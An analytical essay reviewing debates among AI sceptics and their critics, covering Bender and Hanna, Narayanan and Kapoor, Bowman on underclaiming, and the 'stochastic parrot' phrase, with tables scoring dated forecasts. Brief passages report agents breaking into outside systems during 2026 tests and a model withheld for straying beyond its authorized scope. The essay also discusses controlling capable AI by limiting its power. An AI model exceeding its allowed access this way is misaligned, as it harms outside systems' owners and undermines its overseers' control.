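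The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Marcus disputed that it was. This is consistent with Chollet's 2024 proposal, quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, that we will have AGI when it becomes "outright impossible" to create tests that are easy for people and impossible for AI. By that standard, a perfect score on one test only means that its designers must try to write another. The standard is harder to exploit than a fixed benchmark, but we can never be quite sure that a system has met it, since designers who can't think of a new test might only lack imagination.

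### From AGI to "super intelligence"

By autumn 2026, officials in Washington were using a more ambitious term than "AGI", "super intelligence". On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which the Associated Press described as covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

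The change of word avoids the unsettled argument about AGI. Nick Bostrom's standard definition of superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". By that definition, a system with Astra's uneven results would not be the superintelligence that the accord is named after. Yet the accord's main provisions don't need the word, since an auditor can inspect a company's controls without deciding how intelligent its models are. The two governments didn't need a shared name for their talks either, and Beijing's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

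## 2025: The AI Con and AI as Normal Technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* came out in May. Bender and Hanna urge people to refuse much of what companies sell as AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform work over several decades. Readers often treat the two positions as one because both pairs reject talk of imminent superintelligence.

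### Synthetic text and poorer services

Bender and Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Extruding means pushing material through a shaped opening, as factories do with pasta. Bender explained in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* (2025) that she chose the word because it's "a little gross". The name reflects her argument that language models handle the form of words without their meaning. *The AI Con* is more broadly about what happens when managers accept this text in place of people's work.

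In their account, hype spreads through fear of being left behind. Managers worry that competitors will overtake them, and teachers worry about failing to prepare students for future jobs. When someone points out that a product works badly, its promoters make promises about later versions, which Bender calls "citations to the future". She says nobody excuses a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon because a later one will get 50. Managers who believe the promises may cut staff, while others use AI as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted.

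In a review of The AI Con for the Canadian Association of University Teachers, computer scientist Marc Schroeder summarizes how AI hype reaches public services. A hospital or university has too little money, too much demand and a large store of records. A company offers to train a system on the records, cut costs and free up the remaining staff. Bender and Hanna object that teaching and medicine depend on relationships between people, which a system that outputs words can't replace.

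Bender and Hanna's case combines two arguments that need different evidence. One is about performance, such as whether a triage program prioritizes the right patients, and a better program could change the answer. The other is about whether pupils need a teacher who knows them, which depends on what education is for, so better output wouldn't settle it. Bender and Hanna also conclude that hype can do harm even when it is false, according to Wendy Grossman's net.wars review, *The AI Con* (2025). For example, a hospital might dismiss nurses to pay for software that doesn't work.

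The book ends with advice on resisting hype, including questions to ask about any automated system. Suppose a city plans to replace its housing advice line with a chatbot. The questions that Grossman lists would apply like this:

- How did anyone evaluate it? A test on real calls, including confused ones, would be worth more than the seller's demonstration.
- Who benefits, and whom does it harm? The city saves wages, but a tenant who gets the wrong deadline could lose her home.
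- How did the company develop it? The city should find out whose data and labour went into it, and on what terms.

Bender and Hanna also tell readers to avoid words that humanize the system, to reject the excuse that AI is too new to regulate, and sometimes to say no. The list of questions should also include what help callers would get without the chatbot. If they now wait three weeks for an adviser, even an imperfect chatbot might help some of them.

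### What reviewers objected to

Schroeder agrees with most of the book but thinks it relies too much on calling out hype. He argues that governments in Canada and the United States are committed to AI adoption and that only a stronger labour movement could force them to change course. Bender's remark about layoffs supports him. If managers already wanted to cut staff and the hype gave them an excuse, they would still want to cut staff after it was exposed.

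The journalist Jesse Singal, in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article* (2026), objects that Bender and Hanna let moral outrage affect their judgement of whether AI is useful. Bender had suggested that the writer Robert Wright ask a librarian, not a chatbot, for a first overview of why Rome fell. Singal thought this silly, though he apologized for implying that librarians only search catalogues. His general point is sound. Training a model on artists' work without consent may be wrong, but that doesn't make the model's summary of Roman history less accurate.

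One of his opponents, the writer Osita Nwanevu, replied that whether these systems can really think matters economically, because it affects whether a model can replace doctors or only assist them. Employers could judge that more directly by comparing the model's decisions with doctors'.

DAIR's promotional page for *The AI Con* cites a New Scientist reviewer who found many of the book's arguments about social harm correct even if AI systems turn out to be more powerful than Bender and Hanna suggest. It also quotes the New York Review of Books as stating that LLMs can't make mental models of the world, a claim that the Othello experiments contradict.

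### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about how fast AI moves from research into the economy. They distinguish the invention of new methods, such as LLMs, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and from adoption and diffusion, in which people start using a product and organizations change around it. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank follow one example through these stages. Researchers invent LLMs, companies build code editors on them, individuals use the editors to make simple apps, and eventually people may have software tailored to each of them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods needn't cause sudden economic change.

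The main precedent in "AI as Normal Technology" is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. Factories gained much only after their owners redesigned the layout around production lines, reorganized the work, and changed how they hired and trained people.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game has no serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each round of learning on real roads put people at risk. Organizations also rely on unwritten knowledge, which a model can't learn from documents. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that competition can cancel out the gains. For example, if both sides in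 a lawsuit can draft twice as many documents, neither is closer to winning.

"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that AI's wide economic effects will take decades even if methods improve quickly. Radiology has fitted this pattern so far. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

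But a capable agent, unlike an electric motor, might help to reorganize the workplace that uses it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander rejects the claims that AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces speed limits. He also worked on AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves into superintelligence within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. New drugs need trials on people, for instance, and they say societies won't and shouldn't let companies scale up such experiments quickly. This is convincing for medicine but less so for software, where a team can test a change and release it the same day.

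### Doubts about superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They object to diagrams that place animals, people and future AI on a single scale of intelligence, because nobody has defined such a scale. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment. People have gained power through tools and knowledge, so a modern person is "superintelligent" compared with an ancestor who had nearly the same brain.

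Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, so they disagree with Alexander's side mainly about what to do. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining dangerous power, so they try to align its aims with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit its power by keeping people and organizations in control. In the guide, they wrote that doing this without alignment doesn't even seem "particularly hard".

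They also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think fast calculation helps much less in forecasting than in chess, and that the best human teams are already close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to give people the best possible forecasting ability. They replied that they meant trained teams with tools, not people relying on evolved ability alone. An AI's victory in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 makes the forecasting prediction less plausible, although not all the Cup's questions were about geopolitics.

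### The authors' later updates

Narayanan and Kapoor soon had to clarify what they meant by "normal". In the guide they denied being AI sceptics. They also told readers not to adopt their view because GPT-5 had been disappointing, or abandon it after the next breakthrough, because they were forecasting AI's impacts, not its capabilities. This position is consistent, but it rules out the evidence most people would use to judge their forecast.

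In a footnote to the guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the main text, they had presented their framework as valid even then. Narayanan stated the caveat up front in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, where he defended the framework "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. He added that he wasn't very worried about it. An August 2026 essay in the pair's list of essays, *At a glance*, found that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but it rests on only two case studies.

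Other critics accept that AI's effects will be gradual but still reject the label "normal technology." The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that gradual impacts do not imply that AI is continuous with past technologies. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still seemed pretty abnormal. Much of Mounk's disagreement is about the word "normal." The LessWrong objection matters more, because the forecast that AI's effects will take decades depends on AI spreading as earlier technologies did.

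In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought that the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their views on misuse depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, not on slow diffusion, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt it.

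They would strengthen defences rather than restrict what companies release. Their proposals include AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and schools, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time. But they admit that the US government is bad at the coordination their plan needs. If so, even a few months' delay could be valuable to a hospital that has not yet fixed its systems.

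### The two positions side by side

| Question | Bender and Hanna | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Are the models useful? | They don't do what companies sell them to do | Yes, mostly as aids to skilled workers |
| Is progress real? | Promises of future progress are a sales technique | Yes, and it will probably continue |
| What should policy do? | Regulate companies to protect people's rights, and support public services such as libraries | Strengthen defences against misuse, and avoid drastic restrictions on AI development |
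| What would change their minds? | Better performance could answer doubts about quality, but not about labour, consent or human relationships | Recursive self-improvement, or sudden effects across the whole economy |

*The AI Con* and *AI as Normal Technology* come closest to agreeing on laws against present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency and auditing, and a review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that their case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on problems such as deepfakes and misinformation.

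The education writer Audrey Watters attacked the essay from Bender and Hanna's side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She asked what had changed since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about snake oil, and suggested that society may have become used to fraud. A simpler answer is that *AI Snake Oil* was harsher about predictive AI than about chatbots.

Her other, stronger objection is that "normal" makes AI sound like the next step in inevitable progress. She cites the historian David Noble, who wrote that engineers anticipate what powerful people want so that they can keep practising their profession. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. But they agree with AI's promoters that AI isn't going away, and they write mostly about how to adopt it well. Watters wants people to be free to refuse it, and data on how fast AI spreads can't resolve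 that disagreement.

### "Two sides of the same coin"

*The AI Con* opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to human extinction. Bender and Hanna object that such talk distracts from present harms, such as deepfake pornography and automated weapons targeting. Bender had made the same objection to the pause letter earlier that year. They argue that "doomers", who fear catastrophe, and "boosters", who promise utopia, are "two sides of the same coin" because both describe all-powerful AI as imminent and inevitable.

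In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), an interviewer asked Bender whether apocalyptic warnings about AI were an economic strategy. She said yes, and called them a fantasy that leaves people thinking they should buy the technology as soon as possible.

Boosters and doomers both think that extremely powerful AI may arrive soon, but many doomers don't think it's inevitable. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked companies to pause, which would have been pointless if nothing could stop them. The two groups also want opposite policies. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025) quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

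Hanna adds that they are often the same people. Her example, according to KQED's computer-generated transcript, is AI 2027's lead author, who she says works at OpenAI. But the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024, the year before AI 2027 came out, because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly.

### The marketing claim and the events of 2026

If warnings of catastrophe are marketing, one would expect companies to issue them when doing so does little harm to their business, and to keep training and selling models. Staff who agree with the warnings would be expected to have little reason to resign. Companies would also be likely to tone the warnings down if they began to cause hearings and delays.

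In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests, which also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI shouldn't be hard to control. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in the company vested. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) points out that whistleblowers can get book deals and podcast appearances, but these would benefit Coxon rather than Anthropic.

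OpenAI also held back some of its own work. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios, and in September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. If OpenAI had only wanted to make the model sound powerful, it could have released it with a warning.

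These decisions show that OpenAI took some dangers seriously enough to lose time and sales, but they reveal much less about its views on extinction. Any company whose agents were attacking other people's computers would have reason to stop them, if only to avoid lawsuits. Some of the restrictions were also brief. OpenAI says it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. The restart and release fit the marketing claim better than the shelving of GPT-6.1 does.

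Big Technology argues that the warnings can't be marketing, because they invite pauses in AI development just when AI companies need growth to justify their valuations and are preparing to sell shares to the public. This shows that the warnings are expensive for the companies, but it doesn't show what anyone intended, since advertising can backfire. The warnings did not win over every opponent of the industry. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, took them as a reason to "regulate aggressively".

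### The critics' replies

That November, Timnit Gebru defended the marketing claim in an interview with Gil Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. She interprets the warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been amplifying this message ahead of their planned share sales and while seeking defence contracts, and were now using it as "an excuse not to IPO".

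Almost nothing the companies do could count against the claim if warnings before a share sale are promotion and warnings during a delay are an excuse for the delay. Her point about control is easier to test because it implies that companies will support rules that leave them in charge and resist rules that could stop them. Researchers could check this against the companies' lobbying. One of her own stories also complicates the idea that the warnings are a sales strategy. In 2015, before he had a chatbot to sell, Elon Musk told her that AI could kill every human, unlike climate change.

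Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) replies more plausibly that the industry spent years promoting a myth of genius and now seems to believe it. This drops the claim that the warnings are a deliberate strategy, and it is compatible with Coxon's resignation, because people can sincerely believe something that is false or happens to benefit their employer.

The same article quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which people in the industry are believed and critics end up in a "sceptics box". She is right that building a model doesn't qualify someone to estimate the chance of human extinction. Big Technology, which rejects the marketing claim, also calls such percentages guesswork. But researchers inside a company know more than outsiders about how its agents behave in tests, and the warnings of 2026 were partly about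 that behaviour.

Bender told El Español that governments should regulate what companies do, not a "magic thinking machine", and gave cybercrime as an example. A law that made companies liable when their agents break into other people's systems would follow her advice. Coxon could support it too, and neither of them would have to change their mind about extinction.

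## 2026: The charge that critics understate language models

The charge that critics of AI hype give language models too little credit is older than ChatGPT. In October 2021 Samuel R. Bowman, a language-technology researcher at New York University, circulated a paper called *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (Bowman, 2021). A computational linguistics conference published a revised version the following May as *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022). Bowman used "underclaiming" to mean scholarly writing that implies the best current systems are much less capable than they are.

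Bowman also criticized hype, including a prominent 2018 paper's claim that machine translation had reached human parity. But he thought researchers trying to correct such claims had often made false ones in the other direction.

### Old failures cited as current

One of his examples concerns a reading test. In 2017 the researchers Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool programs that answered questions about it, although it did not fool people. Later papers kept citing this result without mentioning which programs had failed. One award-winning paper from 2020 used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". But the 2017 programs came before modern pretraining, and newer ones did much better, as scores that Bowman collected show:

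| Passages | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Altered, easier version | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| Altered, harder version | 39 | 64 | 69 |

XLNet made about half as many errors as ReasoNet on the altered passages, but it still scored 20 points lower on the harder version than on the original. Someone who knew only the 2017 result would have overestimated a weakness that did still exist.

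Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which by then was nearly three years old. Some delay is reasonable because careful analysis takes time, but anyone reviewing the research would have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model, scored 96%. Researchers could have studied DeBERTa with the same methods they used on BERT.

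### Tests made from a model's mistakes

Some researchers build a test by asking people to write questions that a particular model gets wrong. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the scores are easy to misread. If a model answers 95% of 1,000 questions correctly, it will score 0% on a test made from the 50 it missed. A better model that answers 97% correctly, but misses 25 of the same questions, will score only 50% on that test.

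The same method could make a careful person look incompetent. People often disagree about the right answers to questions about language, so a test made only of questions where one person disagreed with the majority would give that person 0%. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability, though one paper had used such scores to claim that language models ignore negation.

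Bowman made a related criticism of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper bases its denial that language models understand anything partly on tests from which researchers had removed accidental clues. Bowman pointed out that in one case, the researchers had used a group of weak models to filter out questions. That doesn't guarantee a score of zero, but it can distort scores in ways unrelated to the skill the test is supposed to measure.

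### A claim about meaning, read as a claim about performance

Bowman was much kinder to Bender and Koller's 2020 paper. He accepted their conclusion that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, if "meaning" refers to a relation between language and something outside it. On that definition, a translation program could have a rich internal model of the world and use it to interpret every sentence, yet still not have learned meaning, because it built the model from text. The conclusion therefore implies nothing about how well the program translates.

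He complained that some people who cited Bender and Koller wrote as though the two had shown that particular models performed badly. But Bender and Koller deserve some of the blame. They had predicted that their octopus could not give useful advice about sticks, and that a language model could not complete "Three plus five equals". Later writers who treated the paper as a forecast of what models would fail to do were partly following its examples.

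### Why understating does harm

Bowman gave three reasons to worry about underclaiming. The most obvious is that a research field can waste time on problems it has already solved and lose the trust of funders and reporters.

Another concerns systems already in use. Biased software for screening résumés can still be useful to an employer. Someone worried about the bias might emphasize the software's limitations to discourage employers from buying it. But an employer who has seen it find good candidates will not believe a researcher who says it understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warning about bias. Bowman offered no evidence that this had happened, but the reasoning is persuasive.

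His last reason was that people can't prepare for advances they refuse to notice. He expected better language technology to disrupt education, medicine and law, and to make mass surveillance more effective. He also summarized arguments that very capable AI could be catastrophic, for instance if its developers become too powerful to hold to account or a system pursues the wrong objective. He called none of these arguments conclusive. Sceptics of catastrophe also need an accurate account of current models to correct exaggerated fears.

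He suggested that anyone who reports a model's failure should state:

- what kind of model failed;
- whether it is much less capable than the best current ones;
- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

Bender and Koller's arithmetic example shows how this would help. They met the first requirement by naming GPT-2. Under the second, they would also have had to mention GPT-3, which could already do such sums. Bowman did not propose the same rule for successes, because developers routinely repeat successful tests on each new model but rarely recheck old failures.

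### Reasons unrelated to hype

The 2021 abstract of Bowman's paper attributed underclaiming to an effort to avoid reinforcing hype. But academics in fields without hype also understate what existing methods can do, because a new method looks better if the old ones look bad, and because there is little reason to publish a solution unless the problem appears unsolved. Many also copy citations from earlier papers without rereading the original work.

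These motives explain some of his examples better than his own explanation does. One of the papers he criticized cited Bender and Koller's claim that form alone can't teach meaning, then proposed a new training technique to improve language models. Researchers who wanted to dampen enthusiasm would be unlikely to announce an improvement in the same paper. The technique still trained models on form alone, so it could not have taught them meaning if the claim was correct.

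Bowman accepted much of this explanation when a reader put it to him online. He said he had chosen the more charitable account partly to keep the trust of the researchers he was criticizing. He also noted that much of the field now analyses existing models instead of developing new ones, which gives researchers less reason to disparage the competition. In the final abstract, he wrote more cautiously that underclaiming is "often" a response to hype.

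The harm is the same whatever the motive, but the remedy may differ. A reviewer can catch a careless citation by asking which model failed, but it is harder to persuade someone who thinks playing down a product protects the public from it.

### "Highbrow misinformation"

By 2025 the charge had spread from conference papers to political and literary writing. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans complained that left-wing intellectuals now treated LLMs as machines for producing plausible word sequences, and considered questions about their capabilities settled. He thought calling a chatbot autocomplete was "maybe a defensible position" in 2023, but no longer. Eryk Salvaggio quotes the piece in *On Flocks* (2026).

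Kelsey Piper's 2026 column in The Argument criticized a June 2025 Atlantic article by Tyler Austin Harper, which said that LLMs "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all" and that they write by making statistical guesses about the next word. Piper borrowed the phrase "highbrow misinformation" from the philosopher Joseph Heath, who had used it for certain claims about climate change. Highbrow misinformation circulates among well-informed readers and is rarely technically false, but it consistently misleads. Articles often include the accurate version, but frame it so that most readers misinterpret it.

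She argues that post-training makes a chatbot more than a next-word predictor. She adds that a chatbot can produce deliberately surprising text on request, and wonders how it could do so if it only output the most likely next token.

That addition doesn't work, because a predictor estimates what comes next from all the preceding text, including the request. "Marmalade" is a very unlikely word after "The judge sentenced him to six months of", but it is much more likely if the prompt has just asked for an absurd sentence about a judge.

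The reader who replied that tuned models still predict tokens was right about how a chatbot generates its output, but we can infer very little from that about what the chatbot can do. Similarly, a chess program that loses to children and one that beats the world champion both choose one move at a time.

Piper's argument from performance is therefore more relevant. She wrote that Claude, the model in her coding agent, could weigh many constraints, work independently for long periods, notice its own mistakes and do tasks that most people could not do even with instructions and examples. She concluded that the best way to predict Claude's behaviour on almost any computer task is to assume a very smart and motivated person is doing the work.

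A reader who shared her dislike of the parrot slogan called that conclusion hyperbolic. According to this reader, Claude Code could not really operate programs with a graphical interface, and few people would trust it with a credit card to book a trip. A smart and motivated person could easily book a flight, so Piper's rule would have led to a bad prediction about that task. But this objection concerns one product at one time, and by Bowman's standard, nobody should cite it against later versions without checking that it still holds.

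Piper also observed that journalists and sociologists mostly scorn AI, while economists, analysts and programmers are mostly impressed. This is her impression, not a survey finding. She thinks the second group has seen AI do work they know is hard. The models may also be better at programming than at journalism, in which case both groups could be right about their own work. Piper accepts that AI systems don't yet write as well as some journalists.

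She is less convincing about how to define intelligence. She suggests that anyone who thinks intelligence requires a body that can explore the world would have to deny that Stephen Hawking was intelligent. But Hawking walked and handled objects throughout his childhood, and he could still see and hear after his illness paralysed him. She has a better answer to people who think intelligence requires consciousness. If they object that a model has no inner experience, she says, they should argue for that directly, because the way a model generates tokens doesn't settle it.

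### The claims behind "stochastic parrot"

Part of the trouble is that people use "stochastic parrot" for several claims, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched. The main ones are:

| Claim about LLMs | What could test it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| They look up which words have followed which | New combinations of words, and probes of internal activity | False |
| They repeat their training data | Comparing the output with the data | True of some passages, false in general |
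| Their skills collapse on unfamiliar problems | Problems written after training | Varies by model and task |
| They can't take in anything new | New information in the prompt | False within a conversation, though the weights stay the same |
| They don't reason | Nothing, until the speaker defines reasoning | Depends on the definition |
| They have no communicative intent | Nothing, until the speaker defines intent | Disputed |
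| They can't be responsible for what they produce | No test of the model alone | Partly a decision for society |
| They have no inner experience | No agreed test | Unknown |

The first claim fits older language models fairly well. Some stored how often each short sequence of words appeared in their training text and used those counts to choose the next word. This method stops working as sequences get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences of five tokens. Most are nonsense, but even a training set of ten trillion tokens could contain only a tiny fraction of the total. A model that responds sensibly to a new paragraph can't be looking it up in a table, so it must have learned something more general.

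The claim about reasoning shows why definitions matter. If reasoning means drawing correct conclusions from unfamiliar premises, researchers can test for it by writing new problems, but if it requires rules that operate on explicit symbols, they have to look inside the model. Some philosophers think reasoning also involves giving reasons to other people and being answerable for them. On that view, even a model that never made an error might not be reasoning, because it might lack the necessary social standing.

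An ambiguous slogan can also unite people who agree about very little. One person may call ChatGPT a parrot because she expects it to fail at mathematics, another because he wants OpenAI held liable for the chatbot's false statements, and a third because she believes that only living things have minds. If ChatGPT proved a difficult theorem, that would be strong evidence against the first view but irrelevant to the second. But if all three people use the same phrase, someone whose prediction has failed can switch to another meaning without noticing.

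### What the authors said in 2026

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, published a post arguing that AI is not a stochastic parrot. She still applies the phrase to language models, but not to the larger "AI systems" that developers build around them. She explained that LLMs learn statistical representations of language and use them to produce short spans of text likely to follow what came before, and that they are not designed to play back text word for word. She also wrote that people associate fluent language with intelligence, and presented the phrase as a defence against the common mistake of concluding that a fluent program must be intelligent.

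Mitchell's distinction makes the phrase more accurate but less useful to critics of chatbots. The public almost never uses a bare language model, so anyone who calls ChatGPT a parrot can no longer count on her support. It is also hard to tell how much of a system's ability comes from the parts around the model. When a coding agent fixes a crash, an ordinary program runs the code and returns the error message, but the language model writes the fix.

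Bender has kept closer to the original argument. In lecture slides, Bender (2026) summarizes her paper with Koller by saying that models such as GPT-3 learn to predict strings and that "their only input is form". This is true of GPT-3. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she said more broadly that language models only manipulate form and imitate how people use language in many contexts. In November she told El Español that there is no mind behind a chatbot's text.

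She also thinks sexism helps explain the hostility to the phrase. In a public exchange quoted in *On Flocks*, she told Salvaggio that the phrase's status as a test of loyalty was "not unrelated to misogyny". He agreed, noting that of the countless metaphors for LLMs, the one that had attracted sustained abuse came from a group of women. Abuse is not an argument against the phrase, but it doesn't answer critics who have given reasons to think the phrase misleading.

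Salvaggio had been defending the phrase "stochastic parrots" and extending it, describing systems made of several cooperating models as "stochastic flocks". In 2026 he announced that he was stepping back from the parrot metaphor for agents. At a gathering of agent designers in San Francisco, he had found that once people hear the phrase, they often "just stop listening". Mitchell's post also made him doubt whether his extension was right, and an earlier remark by Bender had made him wonder whether he was the best person to defend her work.

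He said he still agreed with the original paper, apart from a small reservation about the words "without any reference to meaning". That October, in Salvaggio (2026), *🎯🦜*, he gave his version of the phrase as "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". He acknowledged that this claim is probably narrower or more permissive than the original.

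### Whether a description can answer the charge

Defenders of the phrase can reply that it describes how a language model works and doesn't predict what one can do. Bender (2024) wrote that she and her co-authors coined it "to evoke" the way LLMs synthesize text. In a talk at Berkeley, quoted in *On Flocks*, Salvaggio called it a technical description that helps people judge what they can infer from a model's output. He said it was "not an indictment of what the system could do". If that is right, the phrase can remain accurate even as models become more capable.

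This works for Salvaggio's version, which is about intention and accountability, but not for the 2021 passage, which denied that a model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". Experiments have since shown that some language models do form models of the world and use them. The paper also relied on language models' poor test results, which would have been irrelevant if the parrot were only a description of how the models work.

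An accurate description can also give people false expectations. Suppose a teacher hears that chatbots are parrots, assumes they can only repeat what they have heard, and so writes original homework questions. The pupils may find that a chatbot answers the new questions well. A natural reading of the word "parrot" is that models can only repeat, though Bender did not say so, and sympathetic journalists have adopted that reading. El País explained the metaphor by saying that LLMs repeat their training data probabilistically. El Español wrote that ChatGPT has learned to repeat whatever is most likely, but understands nothing of what it says.

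Bender and Inie sometimes invite the same mistake. In January 2026 they wrote that AI "does not actually answer your questions", presumably meaning that answering requires someone who intends to answer. A reader who wants to know the boiling point of ethanol could easily take this to mean that a chatbot won't provide it. The sentence would mislead fewer people if they had added that the text may be correct but nobody is vouching for it.

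Salvaggio thinks the dispute about capability is a distraction, because expert criticism of LLMs "never" depended on their being useless. Critics of agents can still object to unreliable software, errors that build up over many steps, unclear responsibility and wasted resources. Ray and Guest (2026) take a similar view in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*. They fault both the people who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss LLMs and the people who revise their criticism as the models improve. They think the important questions are what kind of work the models do and whom they harm, including by displacing work done mostly by women.

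They are right that better performance doesn't answer an objection about labour. But several critics made claims about performance, and they should revise those claims when performance changes. In her interview with El País, Bender said that companies are selling something that clearly can't work in the way they say it does. Whether that is true depends on the product and what the company promised, so the answer could change with each new version.

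Salvaggio also asks why a critic would try to convince people that Claude Code doesn't work if those people have a genuine use for it and are willing to hear about its hidden labour and environmental impact. He calls this approach "extremely counter-productive". Bowman made almost the same argument in 2021 about employers and résumé software, and Salvaggio's experience in San Francisco is slight evidence for it. A programmer who has watched an agent repair a program will not believe a critic who says it only repeats old text, and may then disregard what that critic says about the people who labelled its training data.

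## Sceptical forecasts against the record to December 2026

This section compares what critics' dated statements implied people would observe with what they did observe. This is fairer than judging critics by a few selected remarks, which can make them look foolish or prophetic. A forecast held if the implied result appeared, failed if the opposite did, and partly held if the evidence is split. Nobody can test a forecast that sets no date, allows for every outcome, or depends on a term without an agreed meaning. Each statement reflects only on the person who made it, so Bender's claims about meaning don't count for or against Marcus.

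Several sceptical forecasts concern scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Marcus warned that overselling AI could bring on another AI winter, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018). He criticised scaling itself in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), as did Narayanan and Kapoor in "AI scaling myths", a June 2024 post on their blog AI Snake Oil. Two papers by researchers at Apple questioned whether language models can reason. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on altered school mathematics problems, and *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested them on puzzles.

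| Forecast | What it implied | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will beat radiologists within five years | Little need for new radiologists by 2021 | Hospitals kept hiring them | Failed |
| Marcus, 2018: hype could bring an AI winter | Funding might fall at some point | Spending rose | Cannot be tested |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: no pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | Text-only models can't add | GPT-3 could add | Failed |
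| Altman, 2021: thinking computers will soon read legal documents and give medical advice | Both uses within a few years | Chatbots do both, but "thinking" is undefined | Partly held |
| Marcus, 2022: scaling may already be near diminishing returns | Small gains from the next models | Large gains | Failed |
| Marcus, 2022: scaling falters on truthfulness | Larger models still state falsehoods | Less often, but they do | Partly held |
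| Marcus, 2022: AI needs symbols as well as deep learning | Successful systems combine them | Models use code and proof checkers | Partly held |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024: scaling alone won't lead to AGI | No AGI from size alone | Developers added other methods | Cannot be tested |
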